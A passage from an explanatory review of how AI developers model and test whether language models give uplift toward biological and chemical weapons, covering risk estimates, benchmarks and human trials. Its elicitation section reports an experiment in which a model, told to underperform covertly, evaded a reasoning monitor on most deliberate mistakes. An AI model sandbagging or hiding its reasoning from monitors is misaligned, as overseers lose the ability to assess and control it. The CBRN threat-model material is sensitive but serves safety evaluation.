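| Number of people | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | The same |
| Share able to do the laboratory work | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
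| **Result:** people able to do the laboratory work and run the operation | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| **Result:** chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| **Result:** expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

He also estimates that, among those who could do the laboratory work, about two-thirds of the PhDs and between a quarter and a third of the others would manage the rest of the operation. He leaves these figures unchanged in the AI scenario. The model would help with operations, but the people newly able to do the laboratory work would be less capable on average, and he assumes that the two effects roughly cancel. The results come from simulations that draw each input from a range, so multiplying the figures in the table does not reproduce them exactly.

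The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people do not have PhDs and Righetti thinks they are less likely to attempt an attack. If he raises only the graduates' laboratory success, even to 10%, the expected harm stays below 10,000 deaths a year. If AI or other tools also helped to discover new pathogens, the expected harm would reach about 52,000 deaths a year, mainly because he assumes the resulting epidemics would be deadlier.

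Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, reviewed the calculation. Their median for the baseline was also 2,000 deaths a year, but for the AI scenario it was 8,000. The uncertainty matters more than either median. Righetti's 90% interval for the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. One of the weakest inputs is the number of attempts, which he inferred partly from past CBRN plots and from attempts to assassinate US presidents. Better trials of AI models would improve the estimate of laboratory success but not the estimate of the number of attempts.

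Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion and concludes that such a model would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The deaths meet it more clearly than the dollar value does, because the definition is thousands of deaths or *hundreds* of billions of dollars. He chose the ten-point rise in laboratory success before calculating the risk, so he tested a proposed threshold rather than deriving one from a limit on risk. A developer could reverse the calculation by fixing the acceptable increase in deaths and solving for the rise in laboratory success.

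SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has developed a similar approach, mainly for cyberattacks. In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts used models' scores on a benchmark to estimate the probability that someone would succeed in creating malware. They concluded that the models of the time gave a slight uplift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extends the approach to nine kinds of attack. It uses benchmark scores to estimate how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. It finds uplift in the efficacy, speed and reach of attacks.

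When Anterola and colleagues applied SaferAI's method to biology, they judged the evidence too thin to support a numerical estimate. Analysts can check some of their assumptions about cyberattacks against breach reports and financial losses, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that almost no comparable data exist. The team also found no single biological test that covered the whole path to an attack, had been validated by several organisations, and was hard enough that models were not already scoring near the maximum.

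They could describe a future threshold. For example, a model would cross it if the model doubled an attacker's chance of success in at least a tenth of simulations, with the gain coming at the stages where attackers now fail. Righetti's figures still help identify which assumptions matter most, but they are too uncertain to justify a precise limit.

Some developers have not published even the first steps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 2% for its risk-modelling method, largely because the company's framework did not define a method.

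### Are skill and materials the real barrier?

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that access to information is only an early part of an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, a laboratory and specialist training. Much of that training provides tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing and hard to write down. The paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. It also relies on studies in which language models added little to what people could find on the internet. Those models are now long out of date, but the argument does not depend on them, because a clearer explanation does not supply equipment or months of practice.

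The best support for this view comes from the history of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that spent an estimated $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. According to Righetti, the cult failed several times to make biological weapons before it turned to a chemical one. These failures suggest that money and willing members were not enough.

On the other side, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that AI tools can reduce the expertise, time, cost and number of attempts that biological weapons require. The strongest argument for this is that much "tacit" knowledge is advice that nobody has written down in one place. Beginners get stuck because published instructions leave out details and because they can't tell what went wrong. In an ordinary laboratory, they would ask a more experienced colleague. Righetti notes that models can often work out from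 an image why an experiment failed, which is part of what that colleague does.

Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Brent and McKelvey, who reported that models could already guide users through difficult practical work with viruses. They add that laboratory automation could turn some physical work into instructions that an AI system can write. None of the research they review shows anyone completing a weapon, and they conclude that the practical barriers remain but are weakening.

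Help with easier stages can increase the risk even when another stage remains hard. In the invented example, perfect help with planning doubled the expected deaths even though production was as hard as before. A sceptic could reply that the people capable of production can already plan, which is plausible for trained biologists. Otherwise the sceptic has to argue that the chance of success is so low that doubling it hardly matters, and it would have to be very low if a single success could kill 100,000 people.

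Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that tacit knowledge makes uplift hard to measure, which helps explain why the dispute has lasted. But the two sides should be able to agree on what a novice threshold should measure. If practical skill is the main barrier, the threshold should depend on whether a model helps people do the work, as Righetti's laboratory threshold does. Researchers have begun to run trials that test this.

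### Chemical, radiological and nuclear threat models

The same formula applies to the other three kinds of weapon, but attackers fail at different stages. The harm from a chemical weapon depends heavily on how much the attacker makes and how well they disperse it. An attacker who has made a tiny amount of a chemical agent is still far from being able to kill thousands of people, whereas with a pathogen that may be the hardest part. A chemical threshold should therefore give more weight to assistance with large-scale production and delivery.

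An attacker building a radiological weapon does not have to produce the dangerous material, because radioactive sources already exist for legitimate uses. The main barrier is therefore the security around those sources. Much of the damage would probably come from contamination, evacuation and clean-up, so a threshold that counted only deaths would miss most of it.

The case for a single decisive barrier is strongest for nuclear weapons. If a small group had a 1 in 100,000 chance of obtaining the highly enriched uranium or plutonium, an AI model that made every other stage certain to succeed would still leave the group's overall chance at 1 in 100,000. A model could more plausibly help a government that already has the material or the facilities to make it. It might speed up the government's programme or help hide it from other countries, but neither effect fits easily into a formula based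 on many independent attempts. Experts also disagree about the size of the underlying risk. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached vastly different conclusions.

Attackers can also switch between weapons, as Aum Shinrikyo did. If a developer's safeguards stop someone from making a biological weapon, that person may try a chemical one instead, so the safeguards reduce total risk by less than the biological threat model suggests.

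## Tests of biological and chemical capability run on the model alone

The cheapest way to check a model against a threshold is to test it without human volunteers. The developer gives the model questions or computer tasks, marks the results, and compares the score with specialists' scores on the same material. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from a nonprofit that writes several of these tests, puts the cost of developing one at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a good laboratory trial. Running a finished test on a new model costs much less, so developers can repeat it for every release. But some tests are much closer than others to the tasks that attackers get stuck on today, and models mastered the most distant ones first.

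### Knowledge and protocol questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. A model's score is the share it gets right. Ho and Berg think many of the questions resemble a science quiz, possibly because WMDP's designers intended it for research on making models "unlearn" hazardous information (*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, 2025). By 2025, models clearly outperformed human experts on most tests of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 84.8% accuracy on 400 WMDP questions, but only as part of an experiment on deliberate underperformance. OpenAI does not use WMDP to judge whether a model is High.

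In its May 2024 evaluations, the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) tested five language models from major developers on expert-written questions designed so that a web search would not supply the answers. Models matched biology PhD students, according to *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a LessWrong post calling for more demanding tests. The questions were harder than those in earlier tests, such as Biology Olympiad problems, on which sceptics had dismissed high scores because a model could get them by repeating what anyone could have found on Google.

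Protocol questions are closer to laboratory work. LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice tests from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether models can interpret figures, manipulate biological sequences and plan experiments. For its ProtocolQA section, the question writers put a serious error into a published laboratory procedure and describe the failed result, and the model has to say how to fix it. OpenAI turned 108 of these questions into short-answer questions, which are harder because the model cannot pick the answer from a list. It also gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience. OpenAI's threshold for concern is 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 41%, or 45% counting refusals as correct.

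This result is surprisingly weak for a model that beats specialists on tests that look harder, and it suggests that some of the earlier success on multiple-choice protocol questions came from the format. It's also unclear how relevant the test is to a real attack. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct published procedure, and they doubt that planted errors resemble the errors people make.

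### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, tried to test something closer to practical skill with the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Virologists who had or were pursuing PhDs wrote its 322 questions and reviewed one another's work. They aimed for problems that come up in practice and could not be answered with a search engine, including some that depend on tacit knowledge. The questions cover virology methods that could have harmful uses, but leave out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

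Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, often with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

This scoring gives people lower scores than their accuracy on individual statements. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time. The chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. With 85% accuracy on each statement, the score would be 44%, and with 89% it would be 56%. A doubled score on the VCT can therefore reflect a fairly modest improvement on each statement. That improvement could still be important, since one wrong belief can ruin an experiment.

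For the human comparison, SecureBio recruited 36 expert virologists, who could use the internet and answered only questions in their own areas of expertise. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8%, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*, a newsletter post that summarises the 2025 evidence. When o3 was compared with each virologist on the questions that person had answered, it beat 94% of them, or 34 of the 36.

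The claim is fair as a claim about answering questions. It is less secure as a comparison with individual experts, because each expert answered only part of the test and a short test gives a noisy score. It also doesn't show that o3 could replace those 34 people in a laboratory, where much of the difficulty is noticing what has gone wrong without being given a question about it.

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which became the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every virologist who had taken the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of its most capable model with looser safeguards for vetted users, reports scores for three Anthropic models.

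| Model | VCT score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Average virologist, own field | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8%, or 63.1% counting refusals as correct | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, pre-release | 57.8%, leaving out refusals | SecureBio, for OpenAI |

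Gaps of a few points between these models mean very little. Anthropic had just updated the software it uses to run the test, and under the old version Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, which reverses their order. Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the virologists' average of 22.1%, while OpenAI compares scores with 31%, its estimate for the 80th percentile. Every 2026 model in the table scored far above both.

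### Written answers and expert judgement

TroubleshootingBench requires written answers, so a model cannot work backwards from a list of options. OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out procedures they had personally used, and to change several steps if a procedure came from a publication. The scientists then invented realistic mistakes and described what would go wrong, producing 156 questions about 52 procedures that aren't available online. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI again set its mark at the 80th percentile of their scores, which was 36.4%. Astra scored 48%, or 63% with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI thinks the test may soon stop being useful.

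SecureBio's World Class Bio test covers knowledge that SecureBio believes only a handful of leading specialists have. The model writes free-form answers to 96 questions, and the marking scheme lists points that each answer must contain and errors that it must not. In SecureBio's evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 53%, higher than every human expert except one who had answered only two questions. Astra later scored 62%, lower than the 68% scored by the previous OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

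Experts can also question a model freely and judge its answers as they would a colleague's. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours talking to pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. In one exchange, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a follow-up study nobody had yet published. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, but this is a single case that experts chose to report.

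Chemistry has fewer automatic tests, so much of the evidence comes from expert judgement. Anthropic asked specialists to rate the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two chemistry experts thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. With panels this small, changing a reviewer can affect the result as much as changing the model.

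### Agents that work on a computer

The tests closest to real work give a model a computer and a task with several steps. SecureBio's ABC-Bench has three such tasks. In two, the model designs pieces of DNA, and in the third it writes code for a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 beat the median human expert, as other leading models do. SecureBio noticed that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes failed on trivial points, such as indenting code.

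Anthropic uses two longer tasks in which an agent plans how to acquire a pathogen, from beginning to end. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1, and Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. SecureBio has also tested whether an agent can rebuild biological AI models from the papers that describe them. The models rebuilt by Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for those rebuilt by GPT-5.6 Sol.

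Automatic marking becomes unreliable as the tasks more closely resemble the real threat. In one test, a model has to design DNA that would both work and pass the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one target out of ten. Anthropic plans to drop the test. The marking can pass designs that would not work and fail designs that might, and nobody will make the DNA to check the results.

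### What a low score rules out

Developers use many of these tests as rule-out tests, in which a low score is much more informative than a high one. Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented model from the start, thinks there is a 20% chance that Larch can coach a novice through the laboratory work for a known weapon. A model with that ability would pass a certain test 95% of the time, but a model without it would still pass half the time, because answering questions is easier than coaching. If Larch fails, the developer can lower its estimate from 20% to about 2%, whereas a pass raises the estimate only to 32%.

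Now suppose AI models in general get better at answering questions, so that even those that couldn't coach anyone pass 95% of the time. Harmless models are then as likely to pass as dangerous ones, so neither a pass nor a failure changes the developer's estimate of 20%. This happens when a test saturates, meaning that nearly all new models score close to the maximum or far above the mark that used to separate them.

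The tests for the novice threshold have largely reached this point. OpenAI runs four, and once it adjusts for refusals, Astra scores above the mark on all but ProtocolQA. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the tests. A single low score is enough to show that a model isn't dangerous if a dangerous model would have to pass that test. But OpenAI treats Astra as High anyway, so it evidently doesn't believe that a model needs 54% on ProtocolQA to help a novice. That seems reasonable, but it means that the low ProtocolQA score doesn't rule anything out.

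### Epoch AI's critique and the replies

Ho and Berg examined eight developers' published biological evaluations in June 2025 and concluded that they did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. About 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's were sets of automatically marked questions, and most of the publicly described ones had saturated within a couple of years. Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it is difficult and focuses on tacit knowledge, but they were reluctant to infer from any multiple-choice score that a model would help a real person.

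They also complained that nobody outside the companies could assess most of the other evaluations. The companies withheld not only marking schemes, which might help an attacker, but also harmless details such as the range of possible scores. Four of the eight companies appeared to have published no biological evaluations.

Ho and Berg also took seriously the view that physical skill and equipment are the real barriers. Written questions cannot test whether someone has the feel for a procedure, or show whether an attacker could get a laboratory. But Ho and Berg thought sceptics probably overstated the importance of physical skill, and they supported Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because the tests could no longer rule out the danger.

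Developers have since conceded much of this. Anthropic calls its automated tests necessary but not sufficient for judging its most capable models, and also gives weight to experts' reports. OpenAI combines its tests with outside testing and laboratory studies, and its TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished procedures, which partly addresses the complaint about ProtocolQA. On secrecy, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should report about each test, including how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions.

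SecureBio defends model-only tests more fully, although it makes such tests and so has an interest in defending them. In an essay, it accepts that the link between scores and real harm is poorly understood, but argues that laboratory trials are too slow and expensive to repeat for every release. It compares model-only tests to test-tube studies of a new drug, which are far cheaper than clinical trials and help researchers decide which trials are worth running.

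It also suggests that researchers could make the tests more useful by recording where participants in a laboratory trial failed because the model advised them badly, then writing questions about those points. A later model that answers the questions well would probably have helped the participants more. This seems the most promising route, because a few good trials could let researchers interpret scores on many cheap tests as a measured amount of help, instead of a comparison with virologists taking an exam. Researchers still have to show that models with higher scores give more help.

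### Elicitation

A low score is reassuring only if the developer has brought out the model's full ability. In the Larch example, suppose poor elicitation causes a dangerous model to fail 40% of the time instead of 5%, while harmless models still fail half the time. A failure then lowers the developer's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous only from 20% to about 17%.

The most common obstacle is refusal, since developers train their models not to answer many of the questions in these tests. In OpenAI's results on one 60-question test of tacit knowledge, Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63%, which is below OpenAI's mark of 80%. Its score would be above the mark if the 16 or so refusals were counted as correct (90%) or left out (38 out of 44, or 86%).

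Counting every refusal as correct gives a cautious upper limit on the score, since the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. Leaving refusals out can make the score too high or too low, because the questions a model refuses are not a random sample. When SecureBio compared models on a test about human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 was one of only two that outscored GPT-5.5, but it had refused more than 90% of the questions. GPT-5.5 also sometimes declined a task and then completed part of it, so refusals are not always clear-cut.

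A better solution, though an imperfect one, is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful biology tasks, and Anthropic suspects it had worse scientific judgement than the final model. On one of OpenAI's protein tests, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI reports the higher result, which is the right choice if the aim is to find the most a model can do.

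Models also score higher when they have tools and more time. Anthropic normally gives its models two hours for an RNA design task. When it let Mythos 5.1 work for up to 24 hours and study eight graded attempts by an earlier model, the scores improved on every measure. A determined attacker could spend months trying to improve a model's performance, so OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what its models can do.

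Sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, is harder to deal with. OpenAI checked whether Astra could do this by telling it to, and the model's accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it succeeds.

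These experiments show what Astra can do when instructed, and there is no evidence that it underperformed on its biological tests without being told to. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, hardly matters for the novice threshold at present because scores are already high, but it matters a great deal for the novel-threat threshold, where developers still rely on low scores to conclude that a model is below the threshold.

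### Tests for the novel-threat threshold

Few tests measure whether a model could help develop new weapons, partly because the questions need unpublished answers, since a model may have memorized published ones. Test makers therefore have to find laboratories with unpublished measurements of something harmless enough to share with an AI company. The skills that probably matter most, such as having a good new idea and knowing which plan to abandon, are also hard to grade automatically. OpenAI names creative ideation as one of the main barriers for its Critical level, but all of its current tests for that level concern biological prediction.

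In the first of the four tests, the model predicts which altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will still assemble properly. The others concern changes to a human protein, the ability of certain viruses to enter the cells of different mammals, and the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria. The table gives the best result from any version of Astra.

| What the model predicts | Astra's best score | OpenAI's mark |
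|---|---|---|
| Assembly of gene-therapy viruses | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Entry of viruses into mammalian cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of bacterial viruses (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI says the marks for the last three were difficult to set. It chose them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them. Astra is below every mark, but the marks are closer to informed guesses than to measured limits. Astra came closest to the mark on the gene-therapy test, where it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

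Two tests that OpenAI is retiring show how a low score can mislead. In one, a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one did in each question, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. Astra scored 0%. A model that knew there was only one and picked at random would have scored 20%, so the score depended heavily on knowing a fact unrelated to biology. Some versions of Astra worked out the number from the name of a software setting that included "single_true". In the other test, another AI model's predictions served as the correct answers, so a model could do well by learning to copy that model's mistakes.

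Anthropic runs two tests for its novel level, both with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the RNA task, the model receives sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of others and designs new sequences that should score highly. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5.1's predictions beat the 90th percentile of these people, and one of its eight attempts also beat the best of them. Its average fell short of the best person's result, which is Anthropic's higher mark.

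The second task also involves the assembly of gene-therapy viruses, and Mythos 5.1 passed it. Anthropic's pass mark is much lower than OpenAI's: a model passes if its reasoning beats a simple use of ESM-2, a freely available AI model trained on proteins. In OpenAI's version of the task, ESM-2 scores 0.288 and Astra scores 0.528, although Astra had 5,000 labelled examples to learn from and Mythos 5.1 had none. The system cards place Mythos 5.1 "above" Anthropic's mark and Astra "below" OpenAI's, but this may be mostly because the marks differ, rather than because Anthropic's model is more dangerous.

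Anthropic regards both tasks as early indicators of skills that are necessary but far from sufficient for designing a new weapon. Mythos 5.1 does well on both, so the results can't rule out that it could design one. Anthropic judges the model to be below the novel level mainly because experts saw that, in open-ended work, it rarely produced new ideas and failed to challenge weak plans.

### Biological design models

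Biological design models, as well as language models, matter for new weapons. They can propose new protein or genetic sequences and predict how those sequences will behave. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes how scientists used one such model, Evo, to generate 302 new versions of a virus that infects bacteria. Sixteen of them worked, or about one in twenty. That rate is low for a finished product but good enough for a laboratory that can test hundreds of designs.

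The scientists had to give Evo extra training and filter its output, and the virus had a very small genome. A lack of good data also limits these models, especially for rare and little-studied organisms. On EVEREST, a benchmark for predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, specialized tools usually beat large general models such as Evo 2, although the general models had no extra training on viruses. Peppin and colleagues add that models of protein structure learn patterns and include almost no physics or chemistry, so they can't account for conditions such as temperature or acidity.

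Using a design model also takes someone who knows which tool to choose and how to check its output. This used to require a specialist, but a language model might now be able to do it. SecureBio tests this with nine tasks in which a language model operates protein-design tools. GPT-5.5 did about as well as other leading models, but it refused so often that SecureBio could not draw firm conclusions. On a separate design task, Astra had by September become the first model SecureBio tested that could produce plausible protein designs within the time and computing limits.

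A developer that tests its language model without these tools may therefore underestimate what the model can do. OpenAI gives Astra several design models for its test on the evolution of bacterial viruses, but it can only include tools that exist at the time. An open-source model comparable to AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's leading structure predictor, appeared within six months and took a quarter of the computing power to train, according to Teran. A language model that was well below the novel-threat threshold at release could move closer to it when somebody else publishes a better design tool.

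## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

A model can score higher than virologists in an exam and still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to watch people use it. They usually run a randomised controlled trial, assigning volunteers at random to two groups. The control group can use the internet, and the other group can use the internet and the model. If volunteers chose their own group, those who chose the model might also be more capable or more motivated. With random assignment, any other differences between the groups come from chance, and researchers can calculate how large those differences are likely to be.

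Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they give them a substitute task. In planning trials, volunteers write a plan for an imaginary attack, and experts grade it. In laboratory trials, they do harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed to make a weapon. The graders should not know who had the model, since a grader who expects AI to help may mark its users more generously. Volunteers always know whether they had the model, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. Careful researchers also name their main measure before they see any results. A trial with twenty independent measures, each with the usual 5% rate of false alarms, has a 64% chance of showing at least one "significant" difference even if the model has no effect.

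### The planning trials of 2024

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists the main trials before its own. RAND, a US research organisation, randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. If the model had made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one RAND found would still have occurred by chance 64% of the time (p = 0.64). OpenAI compared GPT-4 plus the internet with the internet alone among 50 experts and 50 students. It found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 among 30 experts, and Meta reported none from Llama 3.

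These trials tested models from 2023 and early 2024, so their results don't show what current models can do. Some were also very small. RAND's trial had only fifteen teams, so it could have detected a large effect but would probably have missed a moderate one.

A result that is "not significant" does not rule out a dangerous effect. Significance tests limit the risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, and corrections for multiple comparisons make them stricter. But a developer that wants to rule out danger is more concerned about missing a real effect. It should look at the largest effect consistent with the data, which is often very large in a small trial.

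### Claude Opus 4 and the fivefold mark

In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial in which people with little relevant expertise wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons, with eight to ten people in each group. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those who had only the internet, and those who used the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic's threshold for a serious increase in risk was a fivefold uplift, and Opus 4 appeared to provide about half that.

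Critics noticed that no model could have reached the fivefold mark. The control group scored 25% on average, so even perfect plans would have shown only a fourfold uplift.

The fivefold mark could have been reasonable for a harder task. If the control group had scored 10%, the group using the model would have needed 50% to reach it. But a ratio of scores depends so heavily on the control group's result that a developer can't sensibly set such a mark before knowing how hard the task is.

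Another way to compare the groups is by odds, which are the marks gained divided by the marks missed. A 2.53-fold uplift raises a score of 25% to about 63%. The odds rise from 25:75 to 63:37, or from 0.33 to 1.7, slightly more than a fivefold increase. The result therefore passes "fivefold" when measured by odds, although the ratio of the scores is only 2.53.

Neither calculation measures how dangerous the model was, because that depends on how much more likely a plan that scores 63% is to work than one that scores 25%. Both plans might be hopeless if a single serious gap is enough to ruin them, but the better plan could be much more likely to succeed if an attacker can fill the gaps along the way. The groups were also so small that one or two unusually strong participants could have moved the averages noticeably. Despite this uncertainty, Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Opus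 4 as a precaution.

### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people more time and a wider choice of models. The researchers, mostly from the AI data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, recruited 57 novices for eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without them. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one longer task, either with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

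Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical questions on which expert virologists average 22%, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with models. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% with the internet alone and 41% with models, while experts scored 31%. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

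Models showed no benefit on one set of tasks, a long virology design problem on which the control group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants had to interpret a source instead of finding one. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so the result is hard to interpret.

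The models often did better alone than the people using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with models scored 25%. Most people checked the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may discard the good one. People who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

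The large uplift is also less surprising because most of the tasks were exam questions that the models could already answer, so a novice could gain a lot by copying. The trial shows that people with almost no background in biology can get expert-level written answers from a chatbot, and about 90% of those with models gave no sign of having had trouble with the safeguards. But they would still have to do any laboratory work themselves, and couldn't do it by copying an answer.

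### The first laboratory trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it.

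With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt, bringing the totals to four of five with the model and two of five without, although the paper gives the control group's total as three.

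The trial was more useful for showing how a model can fail someone in a laboratory. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. o1 did not make this mistake, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down. Anthropic also ran a laboratory study with eight people in 2025 and found no evidence of uplift.

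Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop aiming for statistical significance in such trials and record in detail where people get stuck. They also recommended splitting a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed an earlier one. The advice about detail seems right, but a much larger trial had already tried to measure the size of a model's effect.

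### Active Site's trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial so far. According to a co-author's post for METR (2026), it did so because models were already beating biology experts in exams, but nobody knew whether a novice could use one to do laboratory work that was otherwise beyond them.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 people to a group with models and 76 to a group with only the internet. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the materials were harmless and the tasks did not form a complete working process.

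The participants received goals but no instructions. They worked alone and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Active Site blocked the control group from using chatbots and the AI answers in search engines. Everybody had four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment, so the groups started with similar skills. Couriers who took no part in the grading collected and shuffled the samples, so the assessors could not tell which group a sample came from.

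The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the people with access to models (5.2%) and five of those without (6.6%) did so.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
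| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and people with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. If the 25 people who missed too many sessions are left out, the difference in success rates for growing cells becomes significant (80% against 63%). This is suggestive, but the full comparison is more reliable because people who drop out may differ between the groups.

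After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models make people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

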